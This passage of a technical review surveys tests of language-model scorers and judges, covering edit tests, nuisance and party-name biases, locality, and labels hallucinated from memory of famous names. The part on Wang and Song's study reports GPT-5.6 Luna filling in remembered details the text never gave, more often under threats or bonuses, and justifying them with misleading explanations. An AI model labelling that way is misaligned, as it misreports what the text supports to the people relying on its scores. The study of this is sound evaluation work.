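A score can also stay still because the scorer makes little use of the concept's definition. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this with medical conversations in which a language model answers a patient. Another model, Qwen2.5-7B, judged whether each answer met a criterion that doctors had written. For 1,000 conversations, Bagaria and colleagues had a model reverse the criterion, then reran the judge on the same answer.

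The verdict changed in 16.8% of cases for answers by Gemma and in 32.2% for answers by Llama. The verdict on text x under definition c is s(c, x), which is 1 for "met" and 0 for "not met". An edit test changes the text and compares s(c, x) with s(c, x′), whereas this experiment changes the definition and compares s(c, x) with s(c′, x). This is like scoring the same pasta review first for slow service and then for prompt service. A scorer could pass the definition test and still miss a change in the review.

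Whether the low rates indicate a fault in the scores depends on what "reversed" means. If c′ is the exact denial of c, then s(c′, x) must equal 1 − s(c, x), and the verdict should always change. But if c is "advises the patient to see a doctor" and c′ is "advises the patient not to see a doctor", an answer that never mentions doctors meets neither criterion, so the correct verdict is 0 both times.

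The results fit this explanation well. The judge marked the answer as failing both versions of the criterion in 82.4% of the Gemma cases and 64.7% of the Llama cases, and as meeting both in only 0.8% and 3.1%. If an answer can fail both versions by not addressing the subject, only meeting both is clearly an error. Bagaria and colleagues manually inspected the pairs to confirm that the meaning was reversed, but an answer can still fail both versions of a truly reversed criterion. It's also possible that the judge marked criteria "not met" too readily. People could separate the two explanations by applying both criteria to the answers marked as failing both.

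A second experiment by Bagaria and colleagues is closer to an edit test. They kept the conversation and criterion fixed, and had Mistral-7B write one answer that should meet the criterion and another that should violate it. The 493 usable pairs gave these results:

| Judge's verdicts on the two answers | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Both correct | 37.7% |
| Both answers "met" the criterion | 21.7% |
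| Both answers "violated" the criterion | 22.7% |
| Both wrong | 17.8% |

The judge therefore accepted 59% of the answers written to meet the criterion (37.7% + 21.7%) and 40% of those written to violate it (17.8% + 21.7%), a responsiveness of only 0.20. Insensitivity alone can't explain the last row, since a judge that ignored the answers would give both the same verdict. Either the verdicts were partly random or Mistral-7B sometimes wrote the wrong kind of answer. The figure is rough, because the judge is a small model from 2024 and the two answers could differ in much more than the criterion.

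### Label-flip tests

In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) present an open-source tool that generates tests for language-model judges. Its label-flip test rewrites a response to reverse the correct verdict while keeping the topic and overall structure the same. They tried it on four judges, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Average accuracy on the rewritten responses was 63.3% for HarmBench, which covers harmful content, and 50% for FORTRESS, which covers threats to national security and public safety.

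Dev and colleagues used about ten examples from each dataset, so the results for individual judges are very uncertain. If a judge gets five of ten verdicts right, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from 19% to 81%. The score also depends only on the verdict for the rewritten response. A judge that wrongly called the original response harmful would pass by giving the rewritten one the same verdict. An edit test should score both versions and count how often the verdict changes.

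The judges did better on edited transcripts of AI agents carrying out tasks. When the edits introduced a violation, three judges each gave the right verdict on 87.5% of the 16 transcripts and Claude Opus 4.5 on 68.75%, a difference of three transcripts. People had reworked 14 of the 16 edits, mainly because the safety training of GPT-4o, the editing model, had interfered. A person reviewed the HarmBench and FORTRESS edits but didn't change any. Better edits may partly explain the better results, but the tasks differ too much for a firm conclusion.

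### Finding out why a score did not move

An unmoved score can have several causes besides insensitivity, and each calls for a different check.

The most obvious reason for a score to stay still is that the edit failed. Human checks found that about 10% of Dycke and Gurevych's edits to papers had failed, which is far too few to explain their result. But nobody could interpret a sensitivity of 50% without knowing whether 5% or 50% of the edits had failed. The people who check the edits should see the same text as the scorer, without the changes highlighted.

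Researchers should also save the exact text that the scorer received. The program might cut off the end of a long document before scoring it, and then the score can't reflect an edit made there, however good the scorer is.

Evidence elsewhere in the text can justify an unchanged score, so people should rate the whole text and not just the edited sentence. If a review complains about the wait more than once, removing the complaints one at a time also helps. If the score falls only when the last one is removed, the scorer was probably responding to the complaints that remained. If the score stays high after they are all gone, the scorer must be relying on something other than complaints about the service.

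A scorer with a coarse scale may respond to an edit internally without changing its output. Suppose it outputs 1 whenever its internal probability of slow service is above 0.5, and a negation lowers the log-odds (the logarithm of p/(1 − p)) by 3. A review that starts at 0.97 falls to 0.62 and keeps its score of 1, while the same shift takes a review from 0.80 to 0.17 and changes its score to 0. Zhou and colleagues could detect hidden shifts in their experiment because they compared the model's preferences for the two answers, not just its choice. Where those numbers are unavailable, a researcher can ask for a score from 0 to 100 or run the scorer many times and average the results. The unchanged score is still a failure if the predictor receives only the 1 or 0, because the explanation of the prediction will still list slow service.

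A score can also stay the same because it is already at the end of its scale. Sun and colleagues' method has no negative scores, so a text that doesn't mention the service and one that praises its speed may both score 0 for slow service. Running the edit in the opposite direction, or starting from a text with a middling score, leaves room for the score to change.

Sometimes a score stays the same because the scorer applies a different rule from the one the researcher intended. *Not What You Meant* (2026) tests models on scenarios where different accepted meanings of "not" lead to different conclusions. When no meaning is specified, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol use the same default, so agreement between two scorers doesn't show that either is using the intended meaning. The researcher can state the rule in the prompt, including what to do when the text lacks the relevant information, and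 run the test again. If the score now changes, the original definition was the problem.

When none of these explanations fits, a more obvious edit can show what the scorer fails to detect. Suppose the slow service score stays at 1 when "we waited an hour for our plates" becomes "we did not have to wait for our plates". The researcher can then try "our plates came within minutes". If the score falls, the scorer can detect prompt service and probably mishandled the negation. If the score stays at 1, negation isn't the only problem, and the score may depend very little on the review's description of the service.

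## Scores that move when something else changes

If a score for slow service doesn't move when the service changes, nuisance edits can help show what it responds to instead. They can also reveal problems with scores that pass every target edit, because a score can respond correctly to the service and still move when only the food changes.

### Equally accurate readouts

Klein looked for this problem in trained readouts, using CEBaB's restaurant reviews, biographies of surgeons and nurses, and Amazon product reviews. Klein ran each text through two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. At each of seven depths, Klein averaged the activations over the whole text and trained ten linear readouts on the averages, using different methods and settings, for a total of 70 readouts per model for each concept-nuisance pair. The concept layer of Tan and colleagues is also linear, so the results are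 more relevant to bottlenecks like theirs than to prompted scorers.

Klein also controlled how often the nuisance accompanied the concept in the training texts. At the highest setting, 90% of the reviews with bad service also criticised the food, and 90% of those with good service praised it. At the lowest setting, 50%, the opinion of the food didn't predict the opinion of the service. The highest setting is close to the imbalance in ordinary data such as the full set of biographies, where 85% of the surgeons are men and 91% of the nurses are women.

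The table shows how far nuisance edits moved the scores on average, as a share of the score gap. It covers readouts trained at the 90% setting whose accuracy was statistically equivalent to the best readout's.

| Score for | Attribute edited | Edit pairs | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service sentiment | Food sentiment | 86 | 0.54–0.83 | 0.25–0.63 |
| Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 1,451 | 0.09–0.42 | 0.11–0.33 |
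| Negative sentiment | Negation words | 834 | 0.03–0.12 | 0.02–0.11 |
| Negative sentiment | First-person words | 736 | 0.11–0.22 | 0.06–0.25 |

For some of the service readouts, rewriting only the comments about food moved the score most of the way from good service to bad. Target edits would not have revealed this problem, because every service readout close to the best in accuracy responded fully to edits of the service (0.84 to 1.19 of the gap). Accuracy did not consistently predict nuisance sensitivity either, since the rank correlation between them ranged from −0.61 to +0.38, depending on the model and the pair.

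Placebo edits typically moved the scores by 0.01 to 0.06, so rewording alone can't explain the larger figures, although it could explain some of the negation figures. The food figures are the least precise because they come from only 86 pairs, and they would be higher without the filter that removed doubtful edits.

### Where the sensitivity comes from

The main cause is the training data. When Klein trained the readouts at the 50% setting, the average shifts for gender, negation and first-person words stayed within 0.08 of zero for the most accurate readouts. For food, the average shifts with Qwen ranged from 0.15 to 0.54 at the 70% setting and from 0.02 to 0.28 at the 50% setting.

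The product reviews give a second reason to think the training data is responsible. In ordinary Amazon reviews, negation words are much more common in negative reviews (64%) than in positive ones (30%), while the writers refer to themselves about equally often in both (66% and 68%). At the 90% setting, the typical shift was 0.12 to 0.17 for first-person words and only 0.05 to 0.06 for negation. If the readouts were picking up natural associations, negation should have had the larger effect.

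That comparison exaggerates the difference. Removing a negation can make a complaint stronger, which moves the score in the opposite direction from a reliance on negation words. The shifts, measured as increases over training at the 50% setting, were 0.11 to 0.16 for first-person words and 0.09 to 0.11 for negation. Even so, first-person words, which have no natural link to sentiment, had at least as much influence as negation words, which have a strong link.

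Balanced training doesn't always remove the whole effect, because a model may represent two concepts in similar ways. Suppose bad service adds a vector u to the representation of a text and bad food adds a vector v, both of length 1. When only the food changes, a readout that measures how far the representation lies along u will change by u · v, the cosine similarity of the two vectors. This change doesn't depend on how often the two complaints occur together. Klein measured cosines of 0.65 to 0.83 for service and food in CEBaB. More flexible readouts can avoid much of the overlap by giving less weight to what the two vectors share, which may be why the shifts after balanced training were well below those values.

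### Remedies and their cost

Collecting balanced training data can be hard if few people praise the food and criticise the service. Klein also tried two remedies for readouts trained at the 90% setting.

The first is to erase the nuisance from the representations. Among reviews with the same opinion of the service, Klein subtracted the average representation of those that were positive about the food from the average of the rest. Klein then removed the resulting directions from every representation and trained a readout on what was left. In a direct comparison of the two kinds of readout with Qwen, erasure reduced the shift caused by food edits from 0.83 to 0.34, and the shift caused by gender edits from 0.22 to 0.07.

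The second is to choose among readouts by their accuracy on conflicting cases, such as reviews with bad service and good food. This requires nuisance labels for the texts used to choose, but no edits. A score for good food would also be perfectly accurate on these cases, but all the readouts here learned from data in which bad food went with bad service, so nothing in that data favored such a score.

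The next table shows the shifts for the readouts each selection method would pick. Each cell lists Qwen's figure first, then Gemma's.

| Attribute edited | Highest overall accuracy | Highest accuracy on conflicting cases | Same, with erased readouts as candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food sentiment | 0.69 / 0.41 | 0.54 / 0.26 | 0.34 / 0.11 |
| Gender | 0.22 / 0.24 | 0.13 / 0.14 | 0.03 / 0.02 |
| Negation words | 0.04 / 0.04 | 0.04 / 0.03 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
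| First-person words | 0.17 / 0.10 | 0.11 / 0.08 | 0.07 / 0.04 |

AUROC fell by at most 0.012 on average without the erased readouts and 0.007 with them. Some of that loss is desirable because Klein measured it on texts with the same 90% correlation, where a readout gains accuracy by using the nuisance. The best AUROC for service with Qwen was 0.924 when both training and test texts were at the 50% setting, and 0.966 when both were at 90%.

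The remedies lowered AUROC more for toxicity in online comments. At the 90% setting, the most accurate readouts usually ranked harmless comments about Muslims or LGBTQ people above toxic comments that mentioned neither group. Using both remedies cut the shift from 0.43 to 0.15 with Qwen and from 0.31 to 0.11 with Gemma, but lowered AUROC by about 0.035. Klein treats these results as secondary because most of the edits failed the checks.

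Both remedies work only on a nuisance that someone has named and labelled. Erasure also requires access to the model's internal numbers. A developer without that access could still compare prompts for a prompted scorer by their accuracy on conflicting cases.

### Party labels and prompted annotators

A prompted scorer has no concept-specific training set for a developer to rebalance, but it can still use associations from its pretraining. In an early demonstration, *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (Vallejo Vera and Driggers, 2024) used five versions of each of 200 statements about immigration from Austrian election manifestos: one naming no party and one each naming the Greens, the Social Democrats, the centre-right People's Party and the far-right Freedom Party. GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and two Llama models judged whether each version was positive about immigration, negative, or "neutral or unclear".

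Naming the Greens raised the share of positive labels by 13.9 percentage points, and naming the Social Democrats raised it by 6.7. Naming the Freedom Party raised the share of negative labels by 17.2 points. Naming the People's Party had a weaker negative effect, statistically significant only in analyses that accounted for differences between statements. In an earlier experiment by Laurenz Ennser-Jedenastik and Thomas Meyer, ten human coders labelled the same statements, and only naming the Greens or the Freedom Party affected their labels.

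Vallejo Vera and Driggers conclude that party names affect models more than people, but the size of the difference depends on the analysis. When they account for differences between statements, naming the Greens makes models 46 points more likely to give a positive label and people 22 points more likely. The 13.9-point figure comes from an analysis that ignores those differences. The 46 points probably describe statements that could easily be labeled either way, while the 13.9 points also reflect statements whose meaning is too clear for a party name to change the label.

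The journal version of the study, *LLMs as annotators* (Vallejo Vera and Driggers, 2025), also tests whether telling the model to ignore the party removes the effect. The party names still affected the labels, and the positive effect of the two left-wing parties grew. A developer therefore can't assume that listing nuisances in a scorer's prompt will stop them from affecting the scores.

The journal version repeats the experiment with 200 statements on mostly less divisive subjects and finds no systematic differences between the parties. So the models' scores seem to reflect information about a party's position on the issue rather than general approval or disapproval of the party. A scorer could pass this test on statements about road maintenance and fail it on statements about immigration. On the less divisive statements, naming *any* party made GPT-3.5 more negative and GPT-4o less negative.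 Comparing one party with another is therefore a cleaner test than comparing a party with no party, where the mere presence of a party name may cause part of the difference.

All four models date from 2024 or earlier, and the statements were in German, so the results are weak evidence of how current models would do. The design is easy to reuse, though. Inserting a name changes no other words and doesn't require a language model.

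### Human and model judgements of ideology

People also rely on cues, so it's useful to know whether a model relies on them more than people do. *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (Chatterjee, 2026) compared experts' ideology labels for 9,830 news articles with labels from three models. The experts work for AllSides, a company that rates articles as left, centre or right. The models were Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o-mini, and a version of GPT-4o-mini fine-tuned on the experts' labels.

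Llama also rated how favourable each article was to each of its topics, such as Donald Trump or healthcare. Chatterjee then used double machine learning to estimate how these ratings affect the ideology labels. This method predicts both the favourability and the label from the article's list of topics, then measures how the errors in the two predictions vary together. The labels were 0 for left, 1 for centre and 2 for right. An increase of one standard deviation in favourability towards Trump moved the experts' labels 0.043 to the right, Llama's 0.106 and the fine-tuned model's 0.045. In general, the two models without fine-tuning showed effects two to three times as large as the experts'.

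This is weaker evidence than an edit test because nobody changed the articles. Articles that favour Trump may also come from different outlets and make different arguments, and Chatterjee did not adjust for either. The favourability ratings from Llama may also fit its ideology labels unusually well because Llama produced both, but that can't explain the inflated effects for GPT-4o-mini.

Chatterjee argues that you cannot tell from a model's accuracy whether it exaggerates the effects. Llama was slightly more accurate than the original GPT-4o-mini but exaggerated more. However, the fine-tuned model was both the most accurate and the closest to the experts, and three models are too few to establish whether accuracy and exaggeration are related.

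A food edit shouldn't change a service score, but a change in favourability towards Trump should probably have some effect on an ideology score, since praise for a politician is evidence of an article's leaning. A test of an ideology score would therefore need to specify how large the effect should be, perhaps by having people label the original and edited articles.

### Locality

Researchers on image bottlenecks have a related requirement called locality: a model should predict a concept only from the part of the input that bears on it. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2024) defines a concept's local region as a smallest set of input features sufficient to predict the concept fully. For the colour of a bird's tail, this would be the pixels showing the tail. Changes outside the region should not change the score.

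An early test, in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), used saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel influences an output. The map for a wing concept covered the entire bird, and the maps for leg colour missed the leg. But the paper warns that existing saliency methods may not suit concept bottlenecks, so the maps may not accurately show what the models used.

Raman and colleagues blacked out parts of birds in photographs. Blacking out the part relevant to a concept changed that concept's score by 0.113 on average, and blacking out an unrelated part changed it by 0.107. For a bottleneck built without human concept labels, the changes were 0.053 and 0.052. The models could still predict a tail's colour after the tail was blacked out, apparently from the colours of the head and body.

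They also made pictures of triangles and squares in which each shape was independent of the others. Blacking out the relevant shape changed the score by 0.500, while blacking out another shape changed it by only 0.052, so the model looked highly selective. Yet an algorithm that searched for the most damaging changes outside the local region could move the same model's scores across the full range from 0 to 1. The search can produce images that no one would encounter, so realistic edits are the better test for explaining predictions about ordinary restaurant reviews. The search is more relevant when the writer has a reason to manipulate the score.

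Training on more varied combinations of concepts made the models more selective among realistic images, which agrees with Klein's results from balanced training. Raman and colleagues also prove a bound on how accurate a predictor can be without looking at the concept at all. Suppose that s other concepts each have a value that occurs with probability at least β, and that this value predicts the concept with an error of at most α. Then a predictor that uses only those other concepts can have an error of at most

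α + (1 − β)^s

With five such concepts, α = 0.05 and β = 0.5, the bound is about 8%. The second term is the chance that none of the five has its informative value, assuming the concepts occur independently. In real data they often occur together, so the error could be higher.

In *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model*, Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025) added a training penalty for predicting a concept from the wrong region of an image. When they blacked out the region showing a concept, its score still kept 66% to 88% of its value on average, depending on the dataset, compared with 81% to 99% for two earlier models. The penalty had little effect on label accuracy.

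Deleting a passage is the closest text equivalent to covering part of an image. The shortened review can still read naturally, whereas a black rectangle on a bird looks strange. But the relevant passages are harder to identify, because a review can imply slow service without mentioning it or complain about the wait more than once. People would therefore have to mark every passage that bears on the service. A researcher could then compare the effect of deleting them all with the effect of deleting a similar amount of other text.

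### The Construct Validity Protocol

Each of these tests begins with someone naming a nuisance. Li and colleagues make this a formal step in their Construct Validity Protocol, a procedure for designing and checking text measures of social concepts. It has three phases:

1. Define the concept, list the likely nuisances, and collect examples that clearly have the concept, clearly lack it, or are borderline. Experts check whether the scores rank these examples sensibly.
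2. Design the scorer to rely less on the nuisances, for example by replacing people's names with placeholders or extracting only the relevant passages before scoring.
3. Report the evidence on a set of "validity cards".

The most important cards cover the score's stability and its relation to the nuisances. The others cover agreement with an independent measure, differences between known groups, and prediction of outside outcomes. Li and colleagues filled in the two most important cards for their gratitude score. To test stability, they computed the score in eight slightly different ways for 2,000 comments, and the agreement between versions was 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement.

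For the second card, they checked whether adding the score to the nuisance features helps predict human labels of gratitude. It raised AUROC from 0.966 to 0.983, so the score contains some information that the nuisance features lack. But 0.966 is suspiciously high for nuisance features alone, which is another sign that the word counts include words of thanks.

None of the cards requires an edit test, even though Li and colleagues argue for that kind of check elsewhere in the paper. A card reporting responsiveness and selectivity would fill this gap.

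The protocol does use edits in one of its suggestions for designing a scorer, called counterfactual neutralization. A language model rewrites the text x to remove the concept and keep everything else, giving a neutral version x₀. The corrected score is the difference between the two:

corrected score = s(x) − s(x₀)

Li and colleagues propose this subtraction for embeddings but do not test it. It would work perfectly for the earlier score that adds 1 for slow service and 0.5 for bad food. A review with both complaints scores 1.5, and the same review edited to be neutral about the service scores 0.5. The difference is 1, the same as for a review that complains only about the service.

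This subtraction works less well if the scorer outputs a probability. Suppose the log-odds of slow service start at −2, a service complaint adds 3, and a food complaint adds 2. If the reviewer likes the food, removing the service complaint lowers the probability from 0.73 to 0.12, a difference of 0.61. If the reviewer dislikes the food, it lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.50, a difference of 0.45. The corrected score still depends on the food. Subtracting log-odds instead would give 3 in both cases, but only because this example assumes that the effects of the two complaints add.

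The corrected score also includes any side effects of the rewriting, such as a more cheerful tone, so an edit test of it would test the rewriting as well as the original scorer.

### When a correlated cue is legitimate evidence

One objection is that a good scorer should use cues that usually accompany a concept, because they are evidence for it. Suppose all we know about a person's work from their biography is that they are either a surgeon or a nurse. If the two jobs are equally common and 85% of surgeons and 9% of nurses are men, the probability that a man is a surgeon is 0.85 ÷ (0.85 + 0.09), or about 90%. For a woman it is about 14%. A scorer that ignored gender would guess far less accurately.

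Raman and colleagues mention a similar case, in which a model has to infer the colour of a bird's hidden tail from its chest. They nevertheless reject the idea that using such correlations benefits a bottleneck. They argue that the scores would no longer reflect whether the concepts are present, which would make the explanations untrustworthy, and would be less robust when irrelevant features change.

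Who is right depends on what the score is supposed to mean. If it estimates the probability that the person is a surgeon, using gender is legitimate for accuracy, although a developer may still forbid it for fairness. If it indicates whether the biography describes surgical work, gender is irrelevant. Scores in a text bottleneck usually need the second kind of definition, because people will read "slow service" in an explanation as something the reviewer complained about. If the bottleneck also scores food, there is even less reason to use food as a cue for service, because a complaint about food would then count twice.

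Even a strict definition has to allow context to settle what ambiguous words mean. Vallejo Vera and Driggers give the example "We should take care of the situation with the immigrants", which could be welcoming or hostile depending on the party. It is reasonable for a model to use the party's name to interpret this sentence, but not to change the label of a clearly positive one. When Vallejo Vera and Driggers named the Freedom Party, the OpenAI models changed positive labels to neutral more often than the human coders did, which looks like the unreasonable use. GPT-4o also changed 18% of its neutral labels to positive when the Social Democrats were named. That is harder to judge, because the "neutral or unclear" category mixes ambiguous statements, which a party name could clarify, with clearly neutral ones, which it should not affect.

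Even if a definition permits a cue, the cue must be reliable where the scorer will be used. In a hospital where half of the surgeons and half of the nurses are men, gender does not help distinguish surgeons from nurses, but a scorer trained on the biographies would still use it. Chatterjee raises the same concern about political topics that become less divisive after a model's training.

Agreement with human labels can't establish that a cue is permissible, because the labelers may use the cue in the same way. Party names also influenced the human coders in the immigration experiment. Li and colleagues give the example of a toxicity score that agrees with human raters partly because both treat African American English as toxic. The definition therefore has to specify which cues are permissible.

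A prompted scorer may not follow that definition. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels*, ask whether language models that label text apply the definitions people give them or their own. An edit test could check this by scoring the same statements under two definitions, one based on the position the statement expresses and the other on the position its author probably holds. For clearly worded statements, changing the party should have almost no effect on the first score but could reasonably affect the second. If the change moves both scores equally, the scorer is not distinguishing between the definitions.

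## Scores for concepts the text never mentions

A party's name can change how a scorer interprets a vague statement. A well-known name can also influence the score when the text contains no relevant evidence. For example, the pasta review might name a famously expensive restaurant but never mention money. A scorer that marks high prices as present would be wrong because the review doesn't mention them, even though the restaurant is expensive.

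Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, call this missing property *evidential validity*. A label has it if and only if the text supports the label, whether or not the label is true of the world. For a scorer that reports high prices, there are four possibilities:

| | The restaurant is expensive | The restaurant is cheap |
|---|---|---|
| The review supports high prices | Valid and true: the diner complains about a huge bill | Valid but false: the diner misread the bill and complains about it |
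| The review doesn't support high prices | Invalid but true: the scorer remembers the restaurant's reputation | Invalid and false: the scorer assumes that an annoyed diner overpaid |

A *hallucinated concept* is one that a scorer marks as present although nothing in the text supports it. Both cases in the bottom row meet this definition.

Researchers on automatic summarisation drew a similar distinction earlier. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, had people check machine-written summaries and found that every model produced substantial amounts of material unfaithful to the source. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, found that much of this material was true and argued that it can give readers useful background. Such background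 may be useful in a summary, but an explanation that lists high prices implies that the diner complained about them.

### Telling an inference from a hallucination

A review can give evidence for a concept without naming it. "We shared one starter because it was all we could afford" is good evidence of high prices. So is "two plates of pasta came to £90", although the reader has to know roughly what pasta costs. A scorer needs such general knowledge to understand almost any text. It becomes a problem when the scorer uses knowledge about one particular restaurant instead of evidence in the review.

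One way to check is to remove the restaurant's name and ask several people whether the reviewer describes the prices as high. If most say yes, the inference is warranted. Some cases will remain borderline. White tablecloths and a sommelier suggest an expensive restaurant, but a reviewer who mentions them hasn't said anything about the bill. Under the grading prompt in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a concept counts if the text exhibits it "either explicitly or in a subtle manner", but a tangential connection scores only 2 out of 5, which is probably the right score for the tablecloths. For a present/absent score, the concept's definition must specify how strong a hint has to be. Under Wang and Song's prompt, a concept counts only if the text "states or clearly implies" it, which would probably exclude the tablecloths.

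### An experiment with famous names

Wang and Song tested whether language models that label text meet this standard. They took the 1,000 people with the most-viewed English Wikipedia articles over a year, dropped five entries that were not individuals, and gave each of the remaining 995 up to four control names: one with the same first name, one with the same surname, one a single edit away from the famous name, and a synthetic name matched for region and gender.

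The models had to label the occupation, country, age bracket and gender of the person in a short text, and could answer "cannot determine" for each. Some texts contradicted the famous person's real life, either openly ("a 58-year-old plumber living in Winnipeg, Canada") or through clues such as a birth year and a description of mending pipes. Others contained none of these facts, only details such as the person having joined a community choir. Each famous name and its controls appeared in identical texts, so any systematic difference in the labels had to come from the name.

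When asked directly, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna recognised 93% to 99% of the famous people. But under the standard prompt, none of them ever gave the remembered label when the text contradicted it. This fits *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026), which describes how early models relied on memory when researchers changed the names in a passage, while later models readily followed coherent text instead.

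When the text didn't give a person's occupation, age or country, Claude and Gemini always answered "cannot determine", but GPT-5.6 Luna often supplied the famous person's details. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often Luna gave the remembered label for the famous name than for the synthetic one, under the standard prompt and with one extra sentence added.

| Label | Standard prompt | Told to work fast | Threatened with removal for low accuracy | Promised a bonus for specific answers |
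|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 17.0 | 20.0 | 25.7 | 29.3 |
| Age bracket | 14.9 | 16.8 | 23.1 | 27.4 |
| Country | 6.8 | 11.0 | 16.6 | 14.6 |

The control names show that these labels came from memory of specific people. Under the standard prompt, names that shared only a first name or surname with the famous person never produced a remembered label, and near misses did so about 1% of the time. For occupation, the effect was 30.7 points for people who attracted attention throughout the year and only 7.3 points for those whose page views spiked in a single month. Wang and Song also report no effect among the 14 people GPT-5.6 Luna didn't recognise, but this adds little evidence, because even if the model answered from memory 17% of the time for them too, it would produce no cases among 14 people about 7% of the time.

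Under the standard prompt, GPT-5.6 Luna gave 359 unsupported labels for famous names. Of these, 354 (98.6%) were true of the famous person, so fact-checking would have missed almost all of them. The model's explanations could also mislead a reader. For a text saying only that Sheryl Crow likes long walks and keeps a vegetable garden, the model chose "entertainment" and explained that she "is identified as an entertainer". Human coders who know her songs might make the same mistake.

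The threat resembled a request for care. It warned that the labels would be compared with experts' labels and that inaccurate annotators would be removed from the project. Remembered answers are nearly always true, so a model that takes accuracy to mean truth about the world will give more of them. Developers who write "be as accurate as possible" in a scorer's prompt could therefore get more hallucinated concepts. Wang and Song recommend defining accuracy as fidelity to the text and not penalising "cannot determine".

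In another of their experiments, which is closer to a graded concept score, the models rated job applicants' suitability for senior leadership from 1 to 10, based only on a short note. When the note described only hobbies, a famous name raised Gemini's average rating by 0.28 from a baseline of 1.08, and GPT's by 0.22 from 4.70. Claude gave nearly everyone a 5. Gemini's increase held up in the 695 cases that Wang and Song set aside to confirm their findings, but GPT's was not significant there after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.14). Adding that the applicant had once met a famous person at an airport raised GPT's rating by 0.19 when the note covered only hobbies, but lowered it by 0.25 when the note gave the applicant's job, age and income.

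Gemini's result is more worrying for bottleneck models. It never filled in a remembered occupation, age or country, but the name did affect its answers on the leadership scale, which had no "cannot determine" option. A name may still affect a model's graded scores even if the model passes a test with categories. But the effect was small, and all of these texts were short and artificial. Nobody has run the same experiment with restaurants and prices.

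### Why contradicting the text isn't enough

The difference between contradiction and missing evidence matters when choosing edits. A hypothetical scorer might use what the review says about prices when it describes them, and otherwise rely on the restaurant's reputation. The table shows this scorer's "high prices" scores when the review names a famously expensive restaurant.

| Edit | Correct score | Fallback scorer |
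|---|---|---|
| Change "the bill was huge" to "the bill was tiny" | 1 → 0 | 1 → 0 |
| Delete the comment about the bill | 1 → 0 | 1 → 1 |
| Invent a new name for the restaurant, keep the comment about the bill | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Invent a new name for the restaurant in a review that never mentions the bill | 0 → 0 | 1 → 0 |

A contradiction tests whether the score follows the text or the scorer's memory when the two disagree. The fallback scorer passes every such test, because the edited review always contains evidence it can use. Deleting the evidence tests what the scorer does without it. If the score stays at 1, memory is one possible reason, and the diner's general annoyance is another. Changing the restaurant's name in the shortened review separates these explanations, because it removes the reputation and leaves the annoyance.

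The test text must contain both a recognisable name and no evidence about the concept. Deleting the price comment from a review of an unknown café may reveal nothing, because the café has no reputation that could influence the score. Wang and Song point out that random samples rarely include texts with little information about famous people, so a tester will usually have to write them.

### Reminders and masked names

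Wang and Song tried two safeguards. The first reminds the model that the person in the text may share a public figure's name but is not that figure, and tells it to label only what the text says. The second replaces the name with a placeholder. Each safeguard alone reduced GPT-5.6 Luna's remembered labels to zero, and accuracy on occupation, age and country stayed above 99% where the text stated them.

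The reminder lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy at labelling gender from 85.9% to 77.7% on texts that indicated gender through pronouns, partly because the model answered "cannot determine" more often. Masking raised accuracy on the same texts to 100% for all three models, since the name could no longer distract from the pronoun. But masking also removes the information the name provides, which is a drawback in studies where identity matters.

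The reminder worked, but in the party-name experiment, telling models to ignore the party did not remove its effect. One difference is that this reminder denies the connection outright. That denial was true of Wang and Song's invented people but would be false in most news stories that name a president, so the reminder is poorly suited to real documents.

Another proposal is to run the scorer on the text with and without names masked, and to use the masked answer whenever the two disagree. This always gives the same final answer as masking alone, so the unmasked run is useful only for showing how often names affect the scores.

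Masking a name doesn't always hide what it refers to. *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis* (2023) replaced company names in headlines with "Blahblahblah", and noted that other details could still identify the company. Similarly, a review with the restaurant's name masked could still identify the restaurant if it mentions three Michelin stars and the chef's name.

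Masking can also worsen scores for concepts that the text does discuss. In *Anonymization and Information Loss*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini score the risk of a credit downgrade from transcripts of companies' earnings calls. With the original transcripts, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with a 6.1-percentage-point higher chance of a downgrade in the next year. When a program masked names, numbers, places and other identifying details, this difference fell to 4.7 points. Unmasking only the names of companies and people raised it to 5.8, as did unmasking only the numbers.

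To find out what had changed, Wu and colleagues had the model score ten risk factors, such as liquidity, and quote a supporting passage for each. They attribute about 59% of the lost predictive power to cases where the model quoted the same passage but scored it differently after masking, and the other 41% to cases where it quoted a different passage or none.

### The case for using background knowledge

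These results support an objection to evidential validity, which is that a scorer should use all its background knowledge, as a sensible reader would. Wu and colleagues give the example of a company that lays off 10,000 employees. At a struggling retailer this suggests deepening trouble, while at a highly profitable technology company it may suggest disciplined cost control. Masking the name and number makes the two announcements identical.

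There is a mathematical version of the argument in Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *REC-CBM*, a bottleneck model for grading students' written answers. It treats each concept score as a noisy measurement and corrects it using the others:

corrected scores = (Ω + D⁻¹)⁻¹ D⁻¹ s

Here s is the list of original scores, D contains the noise variance of each score, and Ω is the inverse of a matrix describing how the concepts vary together. If the assumptions about the noise and the concepts hold, no other estimate based on the same scores has a smaller expected squared error.

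If high prices and slow service in restaurant reviews each have a variance of 1 and a noise variance of 1, with a covariance of 0.8, the formula changes a review's scores from 0 for high prices and 1 for slow service to about 0.24 and 0.40. The price score rises because slow restaurants in this example tend to be expensive. This is a reasonable estimate of what the restaurant is like, but it misdescribes the review, because the diner didn't complain about prices. An edit that changed only the service would now move the price score too.

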